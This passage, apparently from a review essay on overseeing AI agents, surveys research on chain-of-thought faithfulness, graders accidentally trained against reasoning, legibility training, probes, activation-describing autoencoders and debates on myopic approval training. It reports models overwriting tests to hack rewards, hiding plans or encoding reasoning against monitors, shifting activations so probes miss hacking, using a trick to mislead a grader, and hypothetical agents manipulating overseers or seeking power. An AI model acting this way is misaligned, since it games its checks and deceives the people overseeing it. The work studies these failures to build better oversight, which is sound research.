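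*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method that gets its labels from the model's own behaviour. The model answers the same question twice, once with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and once without. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that leads to correct predictions and less likely to produce reasoning that misleads the simulator.

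The model could not succeed by confessing to a cue's influence every time, because the simulator would also make mistakes if the model blamed a cue that had made no difference. The method improved the monitor's accuracy by 35 percentage points on questions with cues, but by only 2 points on more general changes to the question. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one, and all the questions had two possible answers. Rewriting was about five times as efficient as learning from sampled attempts alone. Hase and Potts also stress that the trained model may still defer to the professor. They reward it for admitting the influence and take no position on whether the influence is good.

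Fu and colleagues tried a wider range of pressures, including requests to deceive someone or to give a wrong answer on purpose. Each task names a target behaviour. One judge decides from the final answer alone whether the model did what the pressure asked for. A second judge reads only the reasoning and decides whether the model attributes its choice to the pressure and commits to the target. The rewards are:

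| | Reasoning admits the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the target behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't | −2 | 0 |

Under this reward, a model that deceives and explains why receives 4, while one that refuses to deceive receives 0. Training changes the answer as well as the reasoning, so it presumably makes the model more likely to give in to the pressure. The monitorability scores wouldn't show this, because they measure how well a monitor recognises the influence, not how often the model gives in.

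Fu and colleagues tested this method and two forms of distillation, in which a copy of the original model with extra guidance acts as teacher. They used three models and three monitors, and the average score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, although scores on some individual tasks fell a lot. With one monitor, reinforcement learning raised the score of Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100. With the same monitor, Qwen3.5-9B improved by less than a point.

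These scores should be interpreted carefully because a model under pressure might have behaved the same way without it. Suppose a monitor flags 70 of 100 deceptive answers, and the pressure caused only 50 of the 100. The monitor may have caught all 50 of those, or only 20 of them along with the 50 others. Its success rate on the answers caused by pressure could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The earlier standard measure uses the upper limit. With the lower limit, scores still rose in 26 of the 27 combinations, and the Mistral result became a rise from 36.6 to 61.6.

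One test case asks a product manager how to advertise a privacy app that secretly collects data, and adds that promotion depends on downloads. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it would refuse to deceive anyone, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. After training by any of the three methods, it linked the privacy claim to the pressure for downloads in its reasoning, and all three monitors recognised this every time. The training therefore made the reasoning more accurate, at least in this case, but the model still advertised the app's privacy. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives when a model is instructed to evade the monitor.

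These candour ratings are not enough for an approval-directed agent, because Hugh would also have to disapprove of the deceptive plan itself. But if later rewards also count, giving the plan a low rating when the agent states it openly gives the agent a reason to hide it again.

### Reasoning that nobody rates

Keeping the graders away from the reasoning doesn't leave it unchanged. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in its reasoning after training on outcomes alone. Anwar and colleagues report that reasoning can become harder to monitor even with no pressure on it. Training on the final output can also spill over, since the same network writes both parts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers it very plausible that such spillover matters more than a small amount of accidental grading. (Redwood Research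 is an organisation that studies AI safety.)

Training can also make written reasoning easier to monitor. Earlier work had reported this effect early in training with rewards that a program can check. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied several model families and subjects and found that the effect depends heavily on the training data, with diverse tasks and instruction-following tasks being critical. Models that reasoned better did not necessarily reason more transparently. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt, and found less evidence that the answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning. A developer who adopts OpenAI's rule would therefore still have to measure how easy the reasoning is to monitor as training goes on.

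### Writing for a weaker reader

Even honest reasoning is of little use to Hugh if he can't follow it. Researchers have defined legibility in several ways, and many of the tests use a strong language model as the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning may be coherent line by line and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a practical test in which a reader model gets an unfinished piece of reasoning, without the problem, and has to predict the final answer. In a second version, the model that wrote the reasoning is also the reader.

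Training can directly aim for solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model plays both a helpful prover, which writes correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, which writes wrong ones that look right. A verifier learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Each prover gets more reward for a solution that convinces the verifier, provided the solution is correct or wrong as its role requires. As the verifier gets better at catching the sneaky prover, the helpful prover has to write solutions that hold up under checking.

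Training for legibility lowers accuracy. The legible model solved about 60% of grade-school math problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the finished solution so that a smaller verifier can check it, without changing the answer. When that answer is wrong, the translator loses reward if its version is especially convincing.

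| Model, tested on 1,024 problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The 22.3% probably makes the original game look worse than it is, because in this version the model wrote its proof without reasoning first, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They did not test the translations on human readers.

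The translation shows why an answer is right, which may have little to do with how the solver found it. That is enough for checking a sum. But if Hugh wants to know whether the car program pressured a buyer on purpose, a convincing account written afterwards by another model won't help much, and he would still have to read the original reasoning.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's rule covers reinforcement learning, but developers also shape reasoning at other stages. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, the model learns to imitate examples, including their reasoning, which recalls written safety rules and works out how they apply. This training doesn't reward the model for hiding a plan from a grader, though it may teach the model what acceptable reasoning looks like.

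The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller one had already affected Opus 4.6. Reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would almost certainly have caught a fault in 8% of episodes, but would have had only about a 1% chance of catching a fault in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. A program can check far more examples by altering only the reasoning and testing whether the score changes.

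In that article Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI later discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of several of its models, including in 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its investigation found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed roughly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that the harm was probably small, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern.

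The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a troubling goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down each time. That is only 15 in every million attempts overall, so the average score would hardly move. But a leading model trains on so many attempts that these penalties might still teach it to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor could probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, but developers would have lost early evidence that something was wrong. Later models trained on its outputs might also learn not to mention such goals.

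### Whether separate credit removes the conflict

Farquhar and colleagues agree that training against a monitor can make bad behaviour harder to detect, but they attribute this to crediting steps with later rewards. They advise developers not to combine a monitor-like reward with full-length ordinary RL unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. In their example, an agent that earns money through a computer sends out malicious code, and a simple scanner catches it. Ordinary RL would reinforce disguising the code, because that step is credited with the money it later brings in. MONA should not reinforce it, because the disguise does not make the step look more useful to the overseer.

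One view is that training on process and training on outcomes are each worth exploring, but mixing them is a mistake. OpenAI's rule and MONA both fit this view. In the example of the desperate buyer, OpenAI's rule corresponds to counting only the price and MONA to counting only the rating, and concealment is the best choice only when both count.

The loan task is the only one of these experiments that changes the credit while keeping the ratings the same. It supports the claim that credit for outcomes can produce hidden reasoning. But reversing the monitor's score hardly changed the result, so the task provides little evidence about what a strong rating does by itself.

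The other experiments don't separate the two. In Baker's and Anwar's experiments, the models could earn a task reward by hacking while a monitor also influenced their training. Hase and Potts didn't reward correct answers, and their model's reasoning became clearer, but they rated candour, which gives a model little incentive to hide what influenced it. Fu and colleagues combined the answer and the reasoning in a single reward. The graders at OpenAI and Anthropic were part of ordinary RL.

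A fairly direct test would repeat Anwar's mathematics task, with the monitor's score credited only to the reasoning and the checker's score only to the answer. Training would then no longer reward reasoning for preparing a hack. But writing a minus sign takes no preparation, so the model could learn to do it from the answer's reward while its reasoning stayed presentable, and the monitor would still detect nothing wrong. The loan task was more favourable to MONA because the agent made its decision from the summary alone, so information about nationality could affect the decision only through the summary.

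Separate credit may therefore remove the incentive to hide a plan without making the reasoning a reliable guide to what the agent does. If Hugh rates reasoning on how sensible it looks, he should expect it to look sensible and give it less weight as evidence. He would need other evidence to judge the action itself.

### Notes the agent will read later

There is more reason to hope that behaviour will keep depending on the text with a stored note than with written reasoning. If the car program deletes Monday's conversation and keeps only a paragraph about the buyer, Friday's decision has to rely on that paragraph. But if Friday's price is also used to train how the program writes the note, the note can pick up hidden content, as the summaries in the loan task did. Hugh can instead rate the note separately.

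A rating that only penalises forbidden content gives the agent no reason to write a useful note. Hugh could adapt the test with unfinished reasoning by giving Monday's note to a small model that hasn't seen the conversation and asking it what the buyer offered, what the program promised and what is still undecided. The rating is the share of questions the small model gets right. A note such as "Leeds, 950, same condition as before" may be enough for the program but would fail, because the small model can't tell what the condition was. Hugh can give this rating on Monday, so it doesn't depend on how the sale turns out, but he has to guess which questions will matter on Friday.

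The small model would not detect a hint that only the program can interpret, so a copy of the program is a better reader for this purpose. Anwar and colleagues show that a monitor which uses the agent's own policy to predict its output has no gap in understanding, although it can still misjudge whether that output is acceptable. Hugh could give the copy the note and see what it would do on Friday. He could then change one fact that the note should leave out, such as the buyer's nationality, have the program write a new note, and see whether the copy's decision changes. It seems safest to use this only as a test, because when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen copy's decisions, the agent learned to influence the copy.

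Hugh could also borrow Kim and Lee's translator. The program would write a note in any form, the translator would put it into plain language, and only the translation would be kept. This avoids teaching the program to write for a weak reader, and Friday's decision would depend on text that Hugh can read. The translator would need to be very accurate, though. Suppose it preserves each fact 99.8% of the time, the rate at which Kim and Lee's translator kept the solver's answer. If the program rewrites its notes a hundred times during a long task, and the errors are independent, a fact from the first day has about an 82% chance of surviving to the end.

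## What intermediate supervision does to hidden activations

Hugh can read Monday's note, change a fact in it and see what the program would do on Friday. But most of what determines the program's decisions exists only as activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, and training on Hugh's ratings changes these too. No published experiment appears to have tested Christiano's encoder-decoder scheme, and no one seems to have trained two otherwise identical agents, one on step ratings and one on outcomes, and compared their activations. The closest evidence comes from research with other aims.

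### What a direct comparison would need

The usual tool would be a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. The simplest kind computes

probability that the step is sound = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. If the probe is right about new examples, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it.

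A network trained only on outcomes would probably pass this test to some extent. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes predicted whether a model's answer would be correct before the model gave it. The theorem by Fan and colleagues suggests that outcome rewards can teach a model to keep track of which steps are valid, though it concerns written reasoning, not activations. A comparison would therefore have to measure how much the step ratings add.

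Suitable pairs of models already exist, though they are reward models, which score solutions instead of writing them. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman's team trained reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the supervision. Step supervision gave better performance at every amount of data, but the comparison didn't cover hidden activations. Probing the activations of such pairs would be an easy first experiment.

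*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a method that researchers could borrow to study agents. It follows one model through training on a flawed reward and shows every saved version the same solutions, which include honest ones, hacks and ordinary failures. The probe directions come from one reference version and stay fixed. Applied to the two agents from the MONA coding task, the method might show whether ordinary RL changes how an agent internally assesses trivial tests, and whether MONA leaves that assessment unchanged. A change in the probe's reading would be ambiguous, because the agent might assess the tests differently or might encode the same assessment in a way the old probe misses.

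### Layers made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of a network trained to predict concepts that people have chosen and named. The network then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues applied this to photographs of birds. They trained one layer to predict 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour, and the rest of the network used those predictions to classify each bird as one of 200 species.

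| Training | What shapes the concept layer | What the second part learns from | Species named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels | about 76% |
| Sequential | Concept labels | The first part's predictions | about 76% |
| Joint | Concept labels and the final error | The first part's predictions | about 80% |
| Ordinary network | The final error | Unlabelled activations | about 83% |

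Under independent and sequential training, a mistake about the species never changes the concept layer, much as a later reward never changes an earlier step under MONA. Joint training mixes the two signals by minimising the final error plus a multiple of the concept error. Keeping the signals separate raised the final error on birds by about four percentage points compared with joint training, but raised it little or not at all on a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays. The difference probably depends on how much of the relevant information the chosen concepts cover.

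These labels are narrower than approval. They record whether a bird has a white throat, while Hugh would also have to judge whether the throat is worth recording. In a concept bottleneck, people make that judgement once, when they choose the list of concepts.

A layer that matches its labels can still carry other information, for example in small variations like those in Cunningham's autoencoder. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the car program has a concept "dent in the door" and gives a dented car a probability of 0.90. Joint training on the sale price could move this to 0.91 when the house in the background looks expensive and 0.89 when it looks modest. Hugh reads "dented" both times, but the part of the program that sets the price can use the difference. If the two kinds of house are equally common and the concept loss is the usual negative logarithm, the average concept loss rises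 by only about 0.00006.

Sequential training removes the incentive to create this signal, but the second part can still learn to exploit any information in the probabilities. Independent training also prevents this, because the second part is trained on labels that are exactly 0 or 1. The safest arrangement for Hugh would therefore be to train the part that uses a code without exposing it to the encoder's small variations. Christiano's joint training of the encoder and the operations exposes the operations to those variations.

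Language models need far more concepts than anyone can list. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds unlabelled neurons beside the named ones when the model generates text. An extra training objective removes information about the named concepts from the unlabelled neurons, so that adjusting a named concept reliably changes the text. This limits one kind of leakage, but information about unnamed concepts can still pass through the unlabelled neurons, where an overseer who reads only the named ones would miss it.

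Other work builds the bottleneck into the observer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a system by Huang and colleagues that answers questions about a model's activations after passing them through a small set of learned concepts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a similar method for reward models. The method breaks a reward model's activations into features that people can often interpret, computes the score from these, and lets a developer change each feature's weight. Hugh could then see why an automatic overseer scored a step highly, but he would learn nothing directly about the agent.

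### Reasoning without words

Some models keep their intermediate reasoning entirely in activations. A language model normally generates a word, then takes that word as input when generating the next. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues skip the word and feed the last layer's activations back in as the next input. These activations can represent several possible continuations at once, whereas a word commits the model to one.

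Training begins with solutions written out in text. At each stage, the program replaces one more written step with vectors and computes the loss only on the remaining text. The vectors themselves have no labels. Backpropagation runs from the later text through the whole chain of vectors, so training is end-to-end across reasoning steps as well as layers, and each vector comes to hold whatever makes the later text more accurate.

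With GPT-2, a small, old language model, the method solved about 34% of grade-school word problems, compared with about 43% for written reasoning and about 17% for immediate answers. On a logic task that required searching through many connections, the vectors did better than written reasoning. Without the gradual replacement, the vectors gave almost no benefit on the word problems, so the model seems to have needed to learn from the written steps before discarding them.

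An overseer can no longer rate the intermediate steps. Hugh can still rate the answer, but the whole chain then counts as one step, and MONA offers no protection within a step. The vectors also resemble the summaries in the loan task, because training adapts each one to its later use. Limiting each backward pass to one vector would prevent this adaptation, but Hugh would then need a basis for rating each vector. A decoder trained to translate vectors into text might provide one, if its translations were reliable.

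### Describing activations in text

The two models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to describe activations and rebuild them, a verbalizer V and a reconstructor R, come close to such a decoder. For a list of activations h, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The formula has the same shape as Christiano's L(x, D(E(x))), but what Hugh can read and what he can't have changed places.

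| | Christiano's scheme | Descriptions of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Images or text that Hugh can read | Activations |
| Code in the middle | Unreadable | English |
| Judge of the match | Hugh | A distance between two lists of numbers |
| What training changes | The code the agent works with | Only the verbalizer and reconstructor |

The finished pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average. The formula doesn't require readable English, but the text stays readable because the models first learn from summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. Without this initial training, some early runs began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

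The finished descriptions show little sign of a hidden code like CycleGAN's. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The descriptions can also reveal information an overseer would want. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and added a variable indicating that it had used none. In the descriptions, this appeared as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's output never mentioned such a trick.

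But a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the description only has to identify the activations. Suppose the car program has one internal state for desperate buyers and another for patient ones. A verbalizer could write "the buyer lives in Leeds" for the first and "the buyer lives in York" for the second. The reconstructor would learn which sentence goes with which state and rebuild both states perfectly, even if no buyer lived in either city.

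*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, that produced something close to this. Researchers started one verbalizer from Claude's honest guesses and another from statements Claude had made false on purpose, then trained both to improve the reconstruction.

| Starting text | Variance recovered | Claims judged true at the start | Claims judged true at the end |
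|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

One likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A verbalizer that learned only the final paragraph, which describes that word, recovered 67% of the variance. The experiment used one small model and relatively little data. Claude Opus 4.6's verbalizer was right far more often, in 64% of its claims about themes and 24% about details, but it recovered less, at 61%. Reconstruction is therefore a poor substitute for Hugh's opinion of a description.

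Šekrst and Geld prefer a test that doesn't depend on the description. When Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, and it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number but gave even ones after seeing a hint that even numbers earned a reward. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, rebuilt the activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the state affects the choice, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it doesn't show whether the state is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards one kind of answer.

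### When a judge rates the descriptions

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supplements the usual reward for reconstruction with one closer to approval. A judge model rewards verifiably true claims in the description and penalises verifiably false ones. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, 50 rounds with the judge made the descriptions substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that they became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

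When the judge took part throughout, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. This is a small but direct example of how approval can affect an intermediate output. Vague claims are safer under such a judge because they are harder to prove false, but they give an overseer less information. The judge also rewards true claims about the text the model is reading, while Hugh would mainly want true claims about what the model is doing with that text, which are much harder to check.

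The ordinary reconstruction reward also has limits. The descriptions improved on every test during the first 100 rounds. With further training, they became worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer and the period of a historical text, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction gradually displaced details useful to an auditor.

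Still, the descriptions contain information that doesn't readily appear in the model's answers. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, and the same was true for judging a blogger's age and a book's period. The descriptions were less useful for deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor the improved method helped much. The model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done without the hint.

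Each description takes about 500 tokens, so Hugh could rate only a sample of what an agent computes. He would also have to decide whether to retrain the verbalizer as the agent changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a pair trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions, with little loss of explained variance. He might therefore be able to freeze the pair during a short period of training. A frozen pair is less likely to keep working through long training on his ratings, especially if the agent benefits from changing how it encodes information.

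### Rewards computed from activations

Several teams have used readings of activations as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. One set of probes flags claims that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and another probe rates the result. A stronger model with web search labelled the examples used to train the probes, but each rating from a trained probe was about 90 times cheaper than one from that model.

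The whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer mistakes, 35 from inserting corrections while it was still writing, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already made roughly 31% fewer false claims. The result therefore supports using probes as judges that need little compute, but much of the gain came from using them while the model was writing rather than from training on them.

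During training, the reward probes measure the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, because the probes don't measure its own activations. This makes the method safer, but it also means that the probes, like a human overseer, rate only the new model's text and not its representations.

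In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised Qwen3-4B, another small model, based on its own activations. The model could earn a reward by solving programming problems or by overwriting the tests. When a probe detected hacking, the training program subtracted a penalty from the reward. In most runs the model hacked anyway. At first it used hacks that the probe already missed. Later its representations shifted, so the probe gave lower scores than it would have given the original model for the same text.

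An ordinary reward produced this shift without any gradient passing through the probe. The model wrote its whole answer in one step, so MONA's credit rule would have made no difference. Removing the competing reward for passing the tests, which an approval-directed agent would not have, might not prevent the shift either. Wong and colleagues cite work by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which models shifted their representations even when the probe supplied most of the reward. Hugh should therefore expect the same problem if he rates internal codes by a fixed rule and trains the agent only on those ratings.

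A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs of the same task suppressed hacking much more reliably than the weaker probe. In repeats of those runs, the model's representations hardly shifted, but in new runs they shifted about as much as with the weaker probe. The probe had become less trustworthy, but an overseer who looked only at behaviour would have missed this because the model wasn't hacking.

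Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose answers were correct except for random errors. These did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the model to learn. A probe's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked during training. These results support the earlier suspicion that Hugh's systematic mistakes would do more harm than his random ones.

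### How much an overseer could read

All these methods assume that the important parts of a network's state can appear in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to measure how large that part is, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked out how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, now and at later words, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

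J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score. A high score means the activations would tend to make the model say that word at some point, if the occasion arose. When the model copied a sentence about a painting while thinking of citrus fruit, "orange" had the highest score in several middle layers.

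These word directions carried meaningful content only from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. At any moment, about 25 of them were active beyond chance, and together they accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Verbalizers can still reach 60% to 80% because the reconstructor is a large model that can infer much of an activation from a few clues, as the false descriptions showed.

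The readable part of a model's representations has more influence than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a readable part made of word directions, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the readable parts brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. When they removed the most active word directions, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed several unwritten steps fell sharply, almost to zero in the strongest version of the test. The removal hurt mathematics less when the model wrote out its working, a support that models lose when they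 reason in vectors.

So an overseer could in principle read much of the deliberate reasoning but only a small part of the total state, and some of the unread part still guides behaviour. In one test, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared among the top words only when the question asked about the time of the events. The car program might also press a desperate buyer without "desperate" appearing among those words. The method finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. The 10% is therefore an estimate for one method, not a firm limit on what an overseer could ever read.

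They also changed this part of the state without rating any activations, by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations when it wasn't interrupted, although it had received no direct training there. Directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in those situations, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

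This is the most encouraging result for Christiano's hope that approval could reach internal representations, though the researchers taught the model what to say instead of rating its answers. Hugh could test ratings by stopping the car program at random, asking what it is considering and rating the answer. The program might start to think in terms he approves of, or it might only learn what to tell him. Removing the relevant directions from its activations and watching what it does would help him tell which had happened.

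## What an approval-trained agent comes to pursue, and what it gives up

The training rule doesn't determine whether the car program adopts Hugh's standards or only learns what to tell him. The theorem about control incentives covers only what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. As long as Hugh can tell good advertisements from bad ones, a program that aims to treat buyers fairly will write the same advertisements as one that aims only for high ratings.

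Alignment researchers call it outer misalignment when training rewards bad behaviour, and inner misalignment when a model has bad aims even without such rewards and pretends to cooperate. Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment.

### Myopic training and myopic thinking

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes agents much harder to train and doesn't clearly make them safer. He saw little reason to expect it to produce agents that think myopically, meaning agents that don't choose actions directly for their long-term consequences.

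If Hugh's forecasts are perfect, then to predict that an advertisement will earn a high rating, the program has to work out who will answer it, how they will haggle and what they will pay. Ordinary RL would reward the same planning. A program trained myopically on good forecasts may therefore learn to plan weeks ahead, and it could use that ability for other purposes.

Ngo also shows that any set of ratings has an equivalent under ordinary RL. If M(s, a) is the approval for action *a* in state *s*, and s′ is the next state, ordinary RL has the same best actions when the reward is

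R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

For example, suppose γ is 1, the program writes an advertisement and then one reply, and buyers who read the honest advertisement ask awkward questions.

| Advertisement | Its rating | Best rating for the reply | Sum of ratings | Ngo's reward for the advertisement | Total with Ngo's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
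| Misleading | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Ordinary RL on the plain sum of ratings favours the misleading advertisement. Ngo's reward subtracts in advance whatever the program could gain from an easier reply, so the total equals Hugh's first rating, which is higher for the honest advertisement. Ngo concludes that the overseer might as well give rewards, and add further rewards later to correct ratings that turn out to be wrong.

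Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, agreed with the algebra but saw no reason to use the conversion. Approval already identifies which action deserves the credit, and after the conversion the agent has to work that out again. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that random scores for actions would also match some reward function, but nobody would expect an agent that follows them to seize power. So whether an approval-trained agent is dangerous depends on how the overseer arrives at the ratings. Ngo himself notes that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence its own training.

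He doubts that tampering is a good reason for myopic training, though. With basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to find and edit the training code by accident. An agent that does so therefore probably intended to, and developers need to prevent that intention from forming. The agents in REALab did tamper by accident, but their feedback depended on blocks they could push.

### Misled in imagination

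Manipulating a person takes less skill than breaking into a training program, and Ngo thinks it is about as much of a problem under myopic training as without it. In his example, an overseer rates each paragraph of a bestselling novel as a program writes it. The program has planned the whole book, including propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book and imagines reading it. The propaganda sways him as he imagines it, so he rates the opening a little higher and reinforces the planning behind it. If he predicts only that the book will contain propaganda, and not the wording, he can't tell whether the propaganda is what will make it sell.

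One objection is that nobody can predict a book in such detail. Ngo answers that an overseer who can't do so also can't reward any plan whose success depends on such details. If a program is building a rocket, for example, the overseer has to know that particular nuts and bolts, made months in advance, will be the right ones. Engineering usually requires more precision than persuasion, so Ngo thinks an overseer who could supervise the rocket could probably also imagine the propaganda well enough to be persuaded by it.

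Hugh can avoid this by imagining how he would finish the book himself, which is the most cautious of the six constructions of approval described earlier. He wouldn't write the propaganda, so he never reads it. But he also gives no credit to an opening that only the program could continue, so Ngo is partly right about usefulness.

Lindner discussed Ngo's example with Filan in 2025. He accepted that a manipulative policy can score best even under myopic training, but thought training was unlikely to produce one, because a network changes in small steps and each step has to earn more approval than the alternatives at the time. Ngo's example, by contrast, starts with a program that already plans to manipulate its overseer.

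Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic story in which every small step does earn more approval. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking it, predicts that he would then give a thumbs-up, and so gives one now. The system learns to make the next chemical a little stronger. Lindner saw no reason why this couldn't happen. He thought the outcome was leaking into the approval, and that the practical question was how often a step that looks good also happens to set up a hack.

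Lindner and Filan agreed that the danger comes when the overseer foresees the high score but not the method. Lindner found it hard to think of plausible cases apart from prediction markets. Filan suggested an agent that hands its task to a company or another program, so that the overseer can be confident the target will be met without knowing how. Lindner agreed that designers have to avoid this case. It seems fairly common, since people often judge contractors this way.

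### Errors in approval and errors in reward

Shah agreed with Ngo that having to forecast is a significant handicap, and that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking. His main defence is that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best outcome, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. An agent that pursues almost any simple reward far enough will find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. An agent trained on approval gets credit for such actions only if the overseer thinks they are right.

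Christiano had similarly argued in Arbital's *Act based agents* that even an agent with the vaguest understanding of people could guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. Shah's own example was a program for a boat-racing game that went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person rating its steering would not have approved of this.

Ngo gave the example of an agent that collects berries. He argued that an overseer who approves of whatever he expects to bring in more berries will also approve of the agent gaining power, because power helps it collect them. Shah said the overseer would disapprove once he saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries. Ngo replied that the overseer could just as well penalise this in the rewards. Shah answered that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. Turner added that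 many separate judgements would all have to go wrong in the same direction to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo didn't think they were separate, since the overseer bases all of them on the same forecast of what will happen.

By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks people usually judge actions this way. For example, most people reject killing one patient to give organs to five others, and he doubts that they calculate anything first. He conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences, but hoped that amplification would keep the overseer more intelligent than the agent. Ngo said the answer would depend on what happens during amplification, and still preferred adding some myopic supervision to mostly non-myopic training.

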